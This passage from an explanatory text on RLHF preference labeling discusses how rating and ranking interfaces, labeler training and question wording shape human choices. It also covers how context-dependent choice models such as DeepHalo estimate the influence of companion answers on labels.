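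Another check is to collect both ratings and choices from the same labeler. An answer that gets a higher rating when shown alone but loses side by side may have an omission that is hard to notice without a comparison. But some disagreement comes from the type of question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes classic experiments in which people chose one option but gave a higher number to the other. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look at an answer again, but it does not show which label is right.

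The order of rating and comparing also matters. Labelers who first rate each answer alone, as InstructGPT's did, record an opinion before they see the answers together. But in Frederick and colleagues' television experiment, rating picture quality before choosing seemed to strengthen the effect of a decoy.

A hybrid interface can collect ratings and rankings in one step. Ou and colleagues had people drag results into boxes labeled from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which recorded the results' order and the distances between them. They recommend this design. For photos, it scored higher than the other five interfaces on measures of how much users liked the results. For summaries, the published statistics show no reliable difference between it and rating a list or either way of ranking one. Some of the evidence is the software's estimate of what people liked, and none of it concerns how the answers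 shown together affect labels.

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general precaution, a 12-item checklist adapted from business psychology. It is meant to help researchers find biases in a task before workers start, and describe the remaining risks to anyone who reuses the data. The paper's review of work from one crowdsourcing conference found that such biases may often affect workers, but that researchers rarely consider them. A checklist cannot show how large an effect is. For preference data, its most useful result might be a record of everything on each screen and the order of the screens, because nobody can look for set effects later without that record.

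### Training people to fit the model

A developer can try to change how people choose instead of changing the reward model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with the path-choosing game described earlier. They steered people either toward choosing the path with more points or toward choosing the path with less *regret*, meaning the one whose decisions come closer to the best possible.

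The table compares people who were steered toward each rule with people who were not. The last column gives the researchers' interpretation of how often a reward function learned from their choices led to near-optimal play.

| Method | People per group | Rule | Choices fitted the rule better | Learned reward worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's points or regret | 39–43 | Points | Yes | Yes |
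| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 | Points | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | 9 | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Developers can't display the points or regret in practice, because if they knew them, they wouldn't need labels. They can train people instead, but the training is demanding. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game did not reliably do so in another, and they reported more trouble focusing than people who had learned to add up points.

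Rewording the question is the easiest method, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers tried to steer people toward a third rule by asking which path they would "prefer to start with", but the only significant shift was toward the regret rule.

These experiments did not involve companions, and the groups that received training or a new question were small. The researchers also note that the rules they compared differ only for sequences of decisions, whereas most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision. The method might be more useful for long conversations or agents that take many steps.

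A better fit does not necessarily make labels truer. Suppose a developer trained labelers to always choose the longer answer. They would agree with one another perfectly, no third answer would change their choice between two others, and a reward model could predict every label, but the labels would not measure accuracy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, but someone who looks only at the labels cannot tell whether the preferences changed too.

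Because the researchers knew the game's true reward, they could also measure how well the learned reward functions performed. Training people to add up points made their choices significantly more predictable, but the reward function learned from those choices performed worse than the one learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in learning from point totals. A developer who checked only how well the choices fitted the rule would have judged the training a success.

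For chatbot answers, a fair test would need a standard independent of the labels, such as planted errors, expert checks or how well the answers work for users. Training that helps labelers find planted errors would make the labels more accurate.

### Estimating the companions' influence

A context-dependent choice model leaves people's choices as they are and tries to separate an item's own appeal from the influence of its companions. DeepHalo, the neural network from Zhang and colleagues, divides the value of an item A on a particular screen into parts:

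value of A on the screen = A's own value + effect of each companion + effect of each pair of companions + …

The logit formula then converts these values into choice probabilities. A decoy for A raises A's value, and a near-copy of A lowers it. In the compromise effect, two extreme options together raise A's value. If all these effects are zero, the model reduces to the ordinary logit model, and IIA holds.

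Suppose people choose A and B equally often, but adding a third answer, C, changes the shares to 59% for A, 39% for B and 2% for C. The log odds of A against B rise from 0 to ln(59/39), or about 0.41. In the model, this change is the effect of C. A developer could subtract it to recover the even split and use the corrected values as rewards. Zhang and colleagues estimate such effects but do not use them to correct a reward model.

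The correction restores the choice between A and B alone, where each answer is still judged in the context of the other. A choice needs at least two answers, so the data cannot separate A's own value from B's effect on it. Without further assumptions, the developer can estimate only how much C changes the gap between A and B. To give every answer a single score, the developer has to add a convention, for example that the effects of all the other answers shown with it average to zero.

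The model also requires data in which the sets vary. To estimate C's effect on the choice between A and B, researchers need choices made both with and without C. For 20 items, there are 380 possible effects of one item on another, and 3,420 effects of a pair of items on a third. Zhang and colleagues' demonstration with four soft drinks used 2,000 simulated choices from every possible set, or 22,000 in all. In data on shopping trips, a version limited to the effects of single items and pairs fitted almost as well as the full model, so modeling real choices may not require the more complicated effects.

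Chatbot answers are harder to model than soft drinks because each prompt produces new ones. The model would have to learn from features such as length, style and similarity to the other answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a feature-based version on about 276,000 hotel bookings, with up to 38 hotels in a set. On new data, the average probability it gave to the booked hotel was about 5% higher than under the best model that ignored companions. This modest gain does not prove that companions affected bookings, since hotels that appear together may also attract similar customers. Assigning companions at random would make the estimates much more trustworthy.

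Nobody appears to have used such a model to correct human labels on chatbot answers. One difficulty is deciding which effects to remove. A developer would want to subtract the influence of a companion answer that makes A look better only because the companion is badly written. But if the companion helps the labeler notice that A leaves out an important warning, subtracting its influence would restore the labeler's earlier mistake. The model estimates both effects in the same way, so telling them apart requires an independent check of the answers.

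The correction cannot be applied to many existing datasets because they lack a record of which answers were shown together. Once a developer has split a ranking of four answers into six pairs and discarded that record, the influence of the other answers remains in the labels but can no longer be estimated.
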